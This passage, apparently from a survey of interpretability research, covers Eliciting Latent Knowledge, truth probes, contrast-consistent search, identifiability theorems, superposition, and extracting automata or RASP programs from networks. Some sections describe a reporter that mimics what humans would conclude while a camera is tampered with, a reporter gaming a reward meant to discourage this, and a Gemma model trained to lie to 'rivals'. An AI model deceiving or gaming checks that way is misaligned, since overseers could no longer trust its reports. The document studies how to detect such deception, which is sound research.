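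A readout can have the same ambiguity as the network it reads. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show. Some plans could let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would still look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering.

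The researchers therefore want to train a second model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal computation. They can provide correct answers only for situations that people understand. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these examples:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is.
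- The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

The two reporters disagree when people would be fooled, but the training data contain no such cases. The problem has the same form as the three-bit example if a XOR b stands for whether the diamond is there and c stands for whether it appears to be there. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which reporter training would produce. But if people mislabel some examples, the human simulator will fit the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes.

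One possible way to discourage the human simulator, which ignores most of the predictor's internal state, is to reward reporters whose answers depend more on that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a reporter could earn this reward without reporting what the state represents. It could work out which situations a person would consider possible, then use the predictor's state as a random seed to choose one of them, so that its answers vary with the state. Such counterexamples show that a training method can fail, but they don't establish how often it would.

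In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) found the same kind of ambiguity in probes for truth. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model's task is to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. In conversations with rivals, these are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to one.

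One of the models, a version of Gemma-2-9B, had been trained with reinforcement learning to deceive rivals, and it did so in every test. At the final layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 when it was used to detect the truth in conversations with rivals. The truth could still be recovered from the same activations, since a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on them.

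Adding the rivals separates the two possible targets, because the truth is now the XOR of the prescribed answer and the user's role, which a linear probe cannot compute from those two bits alone. However, the second probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of the improvement. The probe may also be reading a copy of the secret bit, since the prompt states it. When Jayabahu made the model work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a similar probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 at deeper layers, which is harder to explain as copying. The model in that test deceived rivals less reliably.

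Testing a probe on more data of the same kind does not show whether it works on other kinds. With one prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. When rivals replaced the allies in the same conversations, one probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Looking for truth without labels

Someone trying to detect deception may not have labelled examples of it, and for some questions nobody knows the right answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposes contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. CCS relies on the idea that truth, unlike most other features, satisfies certain consistency conditions. For instance, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one.

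CCS turns each question q into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). It removes the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations, then trains a probe p to minimise

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

summed over all pairs. The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one. The second penalises hedging, since a probe could satisfy the first by always answering 0.5.

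Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this loss does not single out truth. If h is any yes-or-no property of a question q, such as whether q has an even number of letters, then setting p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) makes the loss zero. The first term is [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0, and the second is 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. For n questions, all 2ⁿ ways to assign the answers therefore give a perfect loss.

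Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any probe and any other classification of the questions, we can replace the probe's probability p with 1 − p on every question where the two disagree. The new probe gives the other classification and has exactly the same loss, provided the hedging penalty treats probabilities near 0 and 1 alike. The original penalty does not quite do this, so they corrected it.

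The theorems don't show that CCS will find an arbitrary property in practice, since the probe may be unable to express it or training may favour another solution. But if CCS does find truth, that is due to what the probe can express and which solutions training favours, not to the consistency conditions.

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds. They gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. On ordinary prompts, CCS distinguished positive reviews from negative ones. With the extra words, its accuracy fell to chance, and many of the probes instead detected the extra word with 100% accuracy. Two other methods that don't use labels, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, also detected the extra word.

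In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This result is also ambiguous because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probe may only detect whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the prompt.

In another experiment, Alice gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not state her answer to the final question. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, but almost half of them predicted the wrong answer she would have given. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the correct answer.

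### Can better consistency tests identify truth?

One possible reply is that truth satisfies many more conditions than the one CCS uses, and adding them would exclude features such as "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues agree that this might remove the simplest distractions. But language models can also represent what other people believe, and those beliefs may be just as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Collin Burns, who helped develop CCS, suggested that only a few features would pass the test, so researchers could check each one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet.

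Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B with each term of the loss separately. On five datasets where CCS does well, the hedging penalty alone gave average accuracies of 81–100%, while the consistency term alone gave 60–70%. The hedging penalty pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. This helps when truth is the most prominent difference between the paired texts, and would also explain why the probe can end up detecting an irrelevant but prominent word instead.

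Schouten and Bloem replaced the CCS loss with a measure of consistency that takes the amount of variation into account. For a direction n of length one, they compute

λ = ‖(X⁺ + X⁻)n‖² − ‖X⁺n‖² − ‖X⁻n‖² = 2 Σ (n·xᵢ⁺)(n·xᵢ⁻).

The rows of X⁺ and X⁻ are the activations for the two sides of each pair. λ is strongly negative when the two sides usually lie far from zero in opposite directions. Finding the most negative value is an eigenvalue problem, so the solution is exact and does not depend on random starting weights. Solving it also gives a list of directions, ranked by how consistent they are.

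The ranking shows when a dataset contains more than one candidate for truth. For a set of Amazon reviews, one direction stood out, and CCS was reliably accurate. For a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, no single direction did, and CCS's accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the random start.

Two directions stood out for COPA, a dataset in which the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Schouten and Bloem inspected the examples with the strongest readings along the first direction and found that it tracked whether the answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS probe. The method had ranked a plausible truth direction below a sentiment direction, and distinguishing them required human inspection and labelled answers.

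## Under what conditions is recovery guaranteed?

Several candidates passed the consistency tests for truth, and only labelled answers could distinguish them. In some settings, researchers can prove in advance that only one answer fits the evidence. They call this property identifiability. The answer is unique except for certain changes that would leave the evidence the same, such as reordering the neurons.

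Suppose that variables z = (z₁, …, z_d) produce an input x = g(z), and a network turns x into an activation f(x), also with d entries. In the standard definition, which Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, adopt, f identifies the variables up to a class of changes G if

f(g(z)) = h(z) for some h in G.

The table shows what different choices of G mean when the variables are a temperature T and a current I.

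| Change that G allows | Possible activation | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | (−2I, 3T) | Read each variable from one entry, once its name and unit are known |
| Reordering and nonlinear rescaling | (I³, tanh T) | Read each variable from one entry, but equal steps in the entry are not equal steps in the variable |
| Linear mix | (T + I, T − I) | Read each variable with a linear probe, but not from a single entry |
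| Nonlinear mix | (T + I³, I + (T + I³)³) | Possibly nothing without a nonlinear probe |

A guarantee that allows every invertible nonlinear mix is very weak. It means only that different values of z give different activations, which is already true of transformers with random weights.

Data alone often cannot narrow the class further. If T and I are independent Gaussian variables with the same variance, rotating them by any angle gives two new independent Gaussian variables with that variance. We cannot identify the original pair from their distribution, however much data we have, so a theorem must assume something more, such as labels or sparsity.

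### One function, many representations

A network's function doesn't determine its representation either, as the two XOR networks showed. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyzes this for two-layer linear networks, which compute ŷ = W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activation from W₁x to QW₁x but leaves the output the same.

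This leaves a lot of freedom. For a network that learns where items belong in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that make the items' hidden activations form the outline of an elephant. They also changed the weights of a ReLU network for handwritten digits until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image.

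Some extra requirements reduce the freedom and others do not. Take a network with one hidden unit that has to turn an input of 1 into an output of 1, so that w₂w₁ = 1. Good performance on new inputs depends only on the product w₂w₁, and so does robustness to noise in the input, so neither requirement says anything about w₁ itself. Random errors in the weights are different. If each weight has an independent error with variance σ², the expected squared error of the output is

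σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴.

This is smallest when w₁ and w₂ are both 1 or both −1, which fixes the hidden activation except for its sign. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that, among all the linear networks that solve a task, those most robust to errors in their weights have the same hidden representation up to rotations and reflections. These networks therefore have the same similarities between inputs, measured by the dot products of their hidden activations, but the meaning of a single neuron can differ from one network to another.

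The proof does not show that ordinary training finds these networks, though Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent often favours solutions with small weights. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that it does, by studying networks that draw a picture by computing the brightness at each position. People had bred some of these networks on the website Picbreeder by choosing which pictures to develop, and many of the hidden units in those networks corresponded to recognisable parts or symmetries of the picture. When networks were trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures, their hidden units divided this structure into disconnected and overlapping pieces. Kumar and colleagues called this a fractured entangled representation, and it could not be detected from the finished pictures.

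### When a layer has enough dimensions

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when a network that learns to classify inputs must also recover the variables behind them. They assume that the true probability of each label y depends on the variables as

p(y | z) = softmax(W\*z),

and that the network predicts softmax(Uh(z)), where h(z) is its last hidden activation, with m entries. Let n′ be the number of independent directions in z that affect the label probabilities, which is the rank of W\* after subtracting its average row. If m ≥ n′, every network with the lowest possible cross-entropy satisfies

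h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\*.

The term ν(z) can be any function, but it lies in directions that U maps to zero. The part of the activation that affects the output is therefore linear in the true variables.

The reason is short. A network with the lowest possible loss gives every label its true probability. In a softmax, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their scores, so for any two labels y and y′,

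(u_y − u_y′)·h(z) = (w_y − w_y′)·z,

where u and w are rows of U and W\*. The right-hand side is linear in z, so the left-hand side must be too.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about the labels. Suppose the label is a XOR b with occasional random errors. Its log-odds are linear in the variable "a XOR b" but not in a and b. The theorem therefore guarantees that the last layer of an ideal classifier encodes a XOR b linearly, but it guarantees nothing about a, b or any intermediate step. It also assumes that training reaches the best possible loss.

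If m < n′, the layer is too small to give every label its true probability. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best h is then nonlinear except in special cases. They tested this with n′ = 8 and layers of 2 to 10 dimensions. A nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one below 8 dimensions, and both were almost perfect from 8 upwards.

Getting from a linear mix to one variable per neuron requires stronger assumptions. One theorem in the paper assumes exactly as many neurons as variables, variables and activations that are never negative, and a preference for small activations. These assumptions help because mixing non-negative variables raises the average squared activation. A neuron that holds one variable with mean 1 and variance 1 has an average squared activation of 2, while a neuron that holds an equal mix of two such variables, rescaled to variance 1, has a mean of 1.41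 and an average squared activation of 3. The solution with the smallest activations therefore puts each variable in its own neuron. Zhou and Klindt found that allowing negative variables made the alignment much worse.

### Recovering more variables than dimensions

A layer can sometimes determine more variables than it has dimensions, if few of them are active at once. Suppose the labels depend on n variables only through n′ weighted sums, A\*z, with n′ < n. The layer still needs at least n′ dimensions, however sparse the variables are, but sparsity can make all n variables recoverable from the n′ sums.

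The condition comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements. If at most k variables are nonzero at a time, it requires

spark(A\*) > 2k,

where the spark is the smallest number of columns of A\* that are linearly dependent. If two vectors with at most k nonzero entries gave the same sums, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and A\* would map it to zero. The condition rules this out unless the two vectors are equal.

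For example, let two sums measure three variables:

s₁ = z₁ + z₃, s₂ = z₂ + z₃.

The columns of A\* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Any two are linearly independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3 and the condition holds for k = 1. If only one variable can be nonzero, the sums (5, 0) imply z₁ = 5 and the sums (5, 5) imply z₃ = 5. If two can be nonzero, (5, 5) could also come from z₁ = z₂ = 5, so recovery is no longer guaranteed.

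Zhou and Klindt prove that an ideal classifier's activations inherit this property, and they offer this as an explanation for why sparse autoencoders work. However, the theorem's guarantee of a unique answer assumes that the matrix A is known, while a sparse autoencoder has to learn the directions from activations alone. In their simulations, a method with access to the true variables recovered them almost perfectly. An unsupervised method reached a correlation of about 0.86 when only one variable was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active.

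### How many inputs are enough?

Another kind of theorem concerns the network's whole function. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) covers networks whose outputs are real-analytic in both the inputs and the weights, as with tanh units. If such a network has q weights and we know its architecture, its outputs on almost any 2q + 1 inputs determine its output on every input. (The "probes" of the title are these inputs, not classifiers.) The architecture restricts which functions are possible, unlike in the earlier example of an arbitrary mapping on ten bits, which took all 1,024 inputs to identify.

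Hidden activations reduce the number greatly. In a fully connected network with an invertible activation function σ, such as tanh, each layer satisfies

σ⁻¹(output of layer) = W(input to layer) + b.

If we know the activations on both sides of a layer, the equations relating them are linear in W and b. For almost all weights, we can solve these equations using slightly more inputs than the width of the widest layer. A network with ten layers of 100 units and 100 inputs has 101,000 weights, so the output-only theorem requires 202,001 inputs, while 101 are enough if we can see every layer's activations.

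No finite number of inputs works for all ReLU networks. Three ReLU units can build a narrow bump,

ReLU(x − s) − 2ReLU(x − s − w) + ReLU(x − s − 2w),

which is zero except between s and s + 2w. Whatever inputs a tester chooses, a bump can fit between two of them. Sarangi and colleagues therefore prove an approximate result for ReLU networks. With enough random inputs, any network that matches the target on all of them is probably close to it on average. A rule with a rare exception could satisfy this and still have the exception wrong.

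### Superposition

The three-variable example is a small case of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite orthogonal. Another case is a plane with three feature directions 120° apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, projecting onto the three directions gives 1 for that feature and −½ for each of the others, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. When two features are active with strength 1, the projection for each drops to ½. This interference is tolerable only if features are rarely active together.

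Anthropic (2022) reported that neurons in large language models seldom correspond to one clean feature. It used small models to argue that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, can explain this, because the extra features can lower the network's loss. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways they can occur without superposition. In one, the features are orthogonal but do not line up with the neurons. For example, in the activation (T + I, T − I), both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the two features fit in two dimensions.

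Several findings seemed to support superposition. One neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The same network also appeared to spread a clean car feature across a set of dog neurons. In 2023, Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The median neuron in that layer scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

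Nick Cammarata now thinks that he and Chris Olah misread the car circuit they found in 2019. They had assumed that the network stored the car feature across the dog neurons for later neurons to read out. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the structure they had assumed. He attributes the messy late layers of InceptionV1 to its architecture and to weak tools. He reports that with ordinary architectural improvements, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

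Cammarata argues that most remaining cases come from neurons that start with one concept and extend to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job and that 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

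### What the neuron evidence supports

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the company Goodfire, adds measurements from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among its expert neurons, which the model uses selectively for different tokens, raised its loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, but the descriptions also helped simulate the neurons' behaviour token by token.

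*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B looks polysemantic because it is active for a question about password crackers and for one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The paper reports that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

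Other results are less favourable to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, for the image network AlexNet, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the loss within 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A complete account of one prediction is therefore longer in larger models, though the test does not measure how many functions each neuron has.

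Most of this dispute is about neurons in MLPs, but many probes and interventions use the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. She doesn't expect it among the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, Cammarata's evidence could be sound, but guaranteeing recovery from the residual stream would still require a condition like the one on the spark.

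*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that even the best sparse autoencoder may combine concepts that often occur together. If two concepts with orthogonal directions v₁ and v₂ always appear together, and the autoencoder can use only one feature at a time, a feature for v₁ alone leaves a squared error of 1, while a feature for v₁ + v₂ leaves none. The "blue square" feature in the first section's example arose for the same reason. More training will not separate the concepts, because the combined feature is optimal.

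### Recovering known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested methods against known answers by generating sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They controlled how strongly two concept values, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated in the training data. They compared linear probes with several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

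Probes matched the concepts clearly better than the autoencoders did until the correlation between the two values reached about 0.9. This is unsurprising because probes train on the labels, but it is a good reason to use them when the concepts are known in advance. Most autoencoder features responded to only one concept, but each concept was usually spread over several features, and predicting it as well as possible generally took about ten.

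Mueller and colleagues next increased the feature most correlated with each concept and used probes on the final layer to see which concepts changed. The target concept changed as expected, but so did many others. They define selectivity as the effect on the target divided by the sum of the effects on the values of other concepts. For one standard type of autoencoder on Gemma, average selectivity was 0.25 when the correlation in the training data was low. A score below 1 means that a feature that responds to one concept may not control only that concept. It does not mean that any one side effect was larger than the intended effect, because the denominator adds up several effects.

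Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98, so the side effects did not come from interactions between features. Evidence that two features do not interact therefore does not establish that each one affects only its own concept.

### Scores that mislead

Researchers most often compare recovered variables with true ones using the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true variable with an entry of the activation and averages the absolute correlations. Joshi and colleagues tested the MCC on artificial encoders whose quality they knew, and found that it can be high even when recovery has failed.

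A mean correlation coefficient (MCC) near 1 should mean that each entry of the activation holds one variable. Correlation between the variables is one reason the MCC can be near 1 even when each entry mixes them. Take the activation (2T + I, T + 2I), where T and I have equal variance. If T and I are uncorrelated, the MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.99, although the encoder has not changed.

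The MCC can also be high when variables are missing. Joshi and colleagues built encoders that kept only some of the variables, and the MCC stayed at 1.0 even when just one was left, because it is computed only over the matched pairs. Noise can also score high when there are few samples. An activation of random numbers scored 0.83 when there were only twice as many samples as entries. With m entries and N samples, the score for noise grows roughly as √(2 ln m / N), so searching 4,096 entries with 400 samples would give about 0.2.

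The R² of a linear probe for the true variables was more robust to correlation and noise. But it is the same for (T, I) and (T + I, T − I), so it can only test recovery up to a linear mix. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting a random encoder's score alongside that of the encoder being tested. Mueller and colleagues did this with a randomly initialised autoencoder.

### The cost of finding a unique answer

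An answer can be unique and still take too long to find. In the compressed-sensing example, one could try each of the three variables in turn. With 1,000 variables and ten active at a time, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to try. Faster methods exist, but they are guaranteed to find the answer only under stricter conditions than the one on the spark.

Searching a network for the part responsible for a behaviour can be computationally hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies many versions of this search in multi-layer perceptrons, such as finding the smallest subnetwork that reproduces an output. It proves that many are NP-hard or harder, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, and that several remain hard even if an approximate answer will do. These are worst-case results, so a trained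 network may be easier to search.

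## Can a whole program be extracted from a trained network?

Researchers have extracted complete programs from some small trained networks, although searching for a circuit can be intractable in the worst case. The early work, from around 1990, extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a vector called the hidden state after each symbol.

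A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input symbol. It begins in a start state and accepts a string if it ends in one of its accepting states. For example, a machine with the states "even" and "odd" can compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones (for strings of two bits, this is XOR). The machine starts in "even", changes state at every 1, stays in the same state at every 0, and accepts if it ends in "odd".

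Many machines can accept the same strings, but the smallest of them is unique apart from the names of its states. Two researchers who recover the same mapping and express it as the smallest machine will therefore get the same machine. This machine describes the mapping, but not necessarily the network's algorithm.

### Dividing the hidden states into cells

Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted machines in four steps:

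1. Divide the range of each hidden unit, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. With N units, this makes qᴺ cells.
2. Run the network from its start state and record which cell each symbol leads to. Each cell that the network visits becomes a state.
3. Join the recorded transitions into a complete machine.
4. Reduce it to the smallest machine that accepts the same strings.

Suppose a network for parity has one hidden unit, with a value of 0.2 or 0.3 after an even number of ones and 0.9 after an odd number. With q = 2, the cells match the states "even" and "odd". With q = 4, the values 0.2 and 0.3 fall into different cells, but the fourth step merges them. Too coarse a division is worse, because no later step can separate states that share a cell. This would happen with q = 2 if the value were 0.6 for even and 0.9 for odd.

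Giles and colleagues tested the procedure on a rule they had not seen. A computer program generated a random ten-state machine and labelled 1,000 strings, and three of four networks learned to classify them. The researchers then extracted machines using several values of q. They got the same ten-state machine from two networks, and from one of these at q = 2, 3 and 4. The other machines were all different and usually had more than 100 states. The researchers guessed that the small, recurring machine was the right one, and it matched the hidden rule exactly.

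Tested on all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, each network made errors, usually on less than 1% of the strings, while the extracted machine made none. The machine's accuracy helps someone who wants to learn the specified rule, but the machine misdescribes the network on every string where the two differ.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, also found that different values of q gave different machines for the same network. They chose the smallest machine consistent with the training set. This works well when the network has learned a simple rule, but it could assign a simple rule to a network that has learned a more complicated one.

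### Does the machine depend on the observer?

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that machines extracted in this way can be illusions. In the theory of finite-state machines, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Two hidden states can be very close together and still lead to different outputs for some future input.

One of Kolen's examples is a system that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and keeps only the part after the decimal point. An observer records whether the number is in the lower, middle or upper third of the range. Starting from 0.300 or 0.301 gives the same record for seven steps. At the eighth step the numbers are 0.800 and 0.056, which are in different thirds. Dividing the range into smaller parts would only postpone the split between numbers that start in the same part, because the gap between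 them doubles at every step until they are far apart.

Kolen showed the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three hidden units, using 1,000 starting points within 0.01 of each other. By the 17th step, some points gave one output and some the other, and by the 50th, they had spread over the whole region the network visits. Someone who grouped the starting points into one cell would conclude that the network behaves randomly, although it is deterministic.

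Kolen's second objection is that the kind of machine an observer finds can depend on the number of regions. Suppose an observer checks at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the right or the left. This produces runs such as rrrlll, in which the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. If we collect these runs from wheels of many speeds, no finite-state machine can recognise the resulting language, because it would have to count arbitrarily many r's. A context-free grammar, the next more powerful kind of description, can describe it. If the observer adds a central region, the runs look like rrrccclll, and no context-free grammar can describe the resulting language.

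The example shows that the complexity of a description can come from how someone observes a system. It does not show that one trained network can change its class in this way, because these languages describe a collection of wheels, not a single wheel. Kolen accepted extraction as a way to design a finite-state machine if the network is then thrown away. Some researchers responded by building networks with discrete hidden states or by adding clustering to training. These changes make extraction more reliable, but they don't help with a network already trained in the ordinary way.

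### Splitting states only when a string requires it

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) introduced a method that does not fix the cells in advance. It uses L\*, an algorithm published by Dana Angluin in 1987, which learns a finite-state machine by asking whether particular strings belong to the language and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the proposed machine is wrong, the answer includes a string that it misclassifies.

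Running the network answers the first kind of question. To answer the second, Weiss and colleagues compare the machine that L\* proposes with a second machine, built by dividing the network's hidden states into regions. The division starts as a single region. When the two machines disagree about a string, the network is run on that string to see which machine is wrong. If it is L\*'s machine, the string becomes a counterexample and L\* revises its proposal. If it is the second machine, a classifier splits one region in two. This repeats until the machines agree or time runs out.

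This largely removes the dependence on how the observer divides the hidden states into cells. L\* treats two states as different only when it has a string that makes the network respond differently from each, which is the definition of a state that Kolen wanted extraction to respect. The division still affects which counterexamples the method finds, so a poor division can make it stop too early. In one experiment, the method accepted a two-state machine that matched its network badly.

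Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1. It recovered the correct machine for each in under two seconds. They then trained 54 networks on random grammars and recovered exactly the intended language from 36. The fixed grid was impractical on networks of this kind. Even with q = 2, the grid had 2⁵⁰ cells for their smallest networks, and 1,000 seconds was not enough to extract a complete machine.

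The method also revealed networks that had learned the wrong rule. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Extraction ran out of time, and a proposed machine with 134 states did little better than guessing on the training set. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could represent what the network had learned.

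A finite-state machine can only approximate some rules, such as checking that parentheses are balanced at any depth of nesting. When Weiss and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on such strings, each counterexample led L\* to produce a machine that handled one more level, up to a depth of eight. One later counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, so the network had not learned the intended rule either.

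Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, took the opposite approach. They started with many separate states and combined those that appeared equivalent. Their method extracted faithful automata for all the Tomita languages and performed better with more data.

In 2024, Michaud and colleagues introduced MIPS, a system that extracts Python code from a trained recurrent network. It converts the network's hidden state into bits or integers, records the resulting finite-state machine as a table and searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs without access to a trained network, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not.

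### A programming language for transformers

A transformer has no single hidden state that it updates from one symbol to the next, so a finite-state machine is an awkward description of it. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer:

- *Select* compares pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, such as "same token" or "one position earlier".
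- *Aggregate* averages a value over the marked positions. Together, select and aggregate correspond to an attention head.
- *Element-wise* operations apply a function at each position separately, like an MLP.

To find the share of ones in 01101, for instance, a program selects every position and averages the bits, which gives 3/5.

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can test recovery methods on the compiled transformer because they already know the algorithm it implements. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists two benchmarks of such programs. One contains 121 programs that GPT-4 generated, and the other contains 86 programs with their compiled transformers.

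However, attention in compiled transformers is all-or-nothing, while trained transformers spread attention smoothly over positions. Compiled transformers also often have more layers than they need. A method that recovers the program from a compiled model may therefore fail on a trained one. Researchers have tried to make compiled models more like trained ones by converting them into transformers whose weights have the same statistical distribution as trained weights. Friedman and colleagues instead constrained training so that the learned weights always correspond to a valid program.

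### Rewriting a trained transformer as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from transformers they trained in the ordinary way. Their method rewrites the whole transformer as an equivalent program and then simplifies that program.

The rewriting relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. At the start, the vector at each position is Et + Pp, where t marks which token is there, p marks the position, and E and P are learned matrices. Before the softmax, an attention head scores a pair of positions i and j as

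(Etᵢ + Ppᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (Etⱼ + Ppⱼ),

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives four terms, for token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a select line in the program. The matrix in the first term, EᵀQᵀKE, has one row and one column for each token, so an entry shows how strongly one token attends to another.

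These matrices come from the weights, so the method relies on more than activations. Using the weights also avoids part of the ambiguity that Braun and colleagues demonstrated. Rotating the hidden space changes E, Q and K individually, but the product EᵀQᵀKE stays the same if the other weights change to match.

The method repeats this expansion at every layer and keeps a separate variable for each path through the network. Each MLP becomes an element-wise operation that at first keeps its learned function. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting program computes exactly what the transformer does if layer normalisation is linear. Layer normalisation rescales each activation by its own standard deviation, so the assumption holds only if a constant scale works about as well.

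An exact translation can be far too long to read. In a model with four layers and four attention heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold at each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. The last layer has to compare all pairs of its 2,000 input variables, which takes 4 million select lines per head. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines.

### Pruning and simplifying

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues test which connections the model needs. Each connection has an adjustable gate, and closing the gate replaces the signal with a constant, an intervention that removes all information about the input. Training adjusts the gates and constants to minimise

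KL(original outputs ‖ pruned outputs) + λ × (expected number of open connections).

The KL term measures how much the outputs have changed, and a larger λ gives a shorter program. Pruning starts with connections between whole components, then moves to individual paths and finally to the terms inside the attention scores. This order avoids writing out all 16 million lines.

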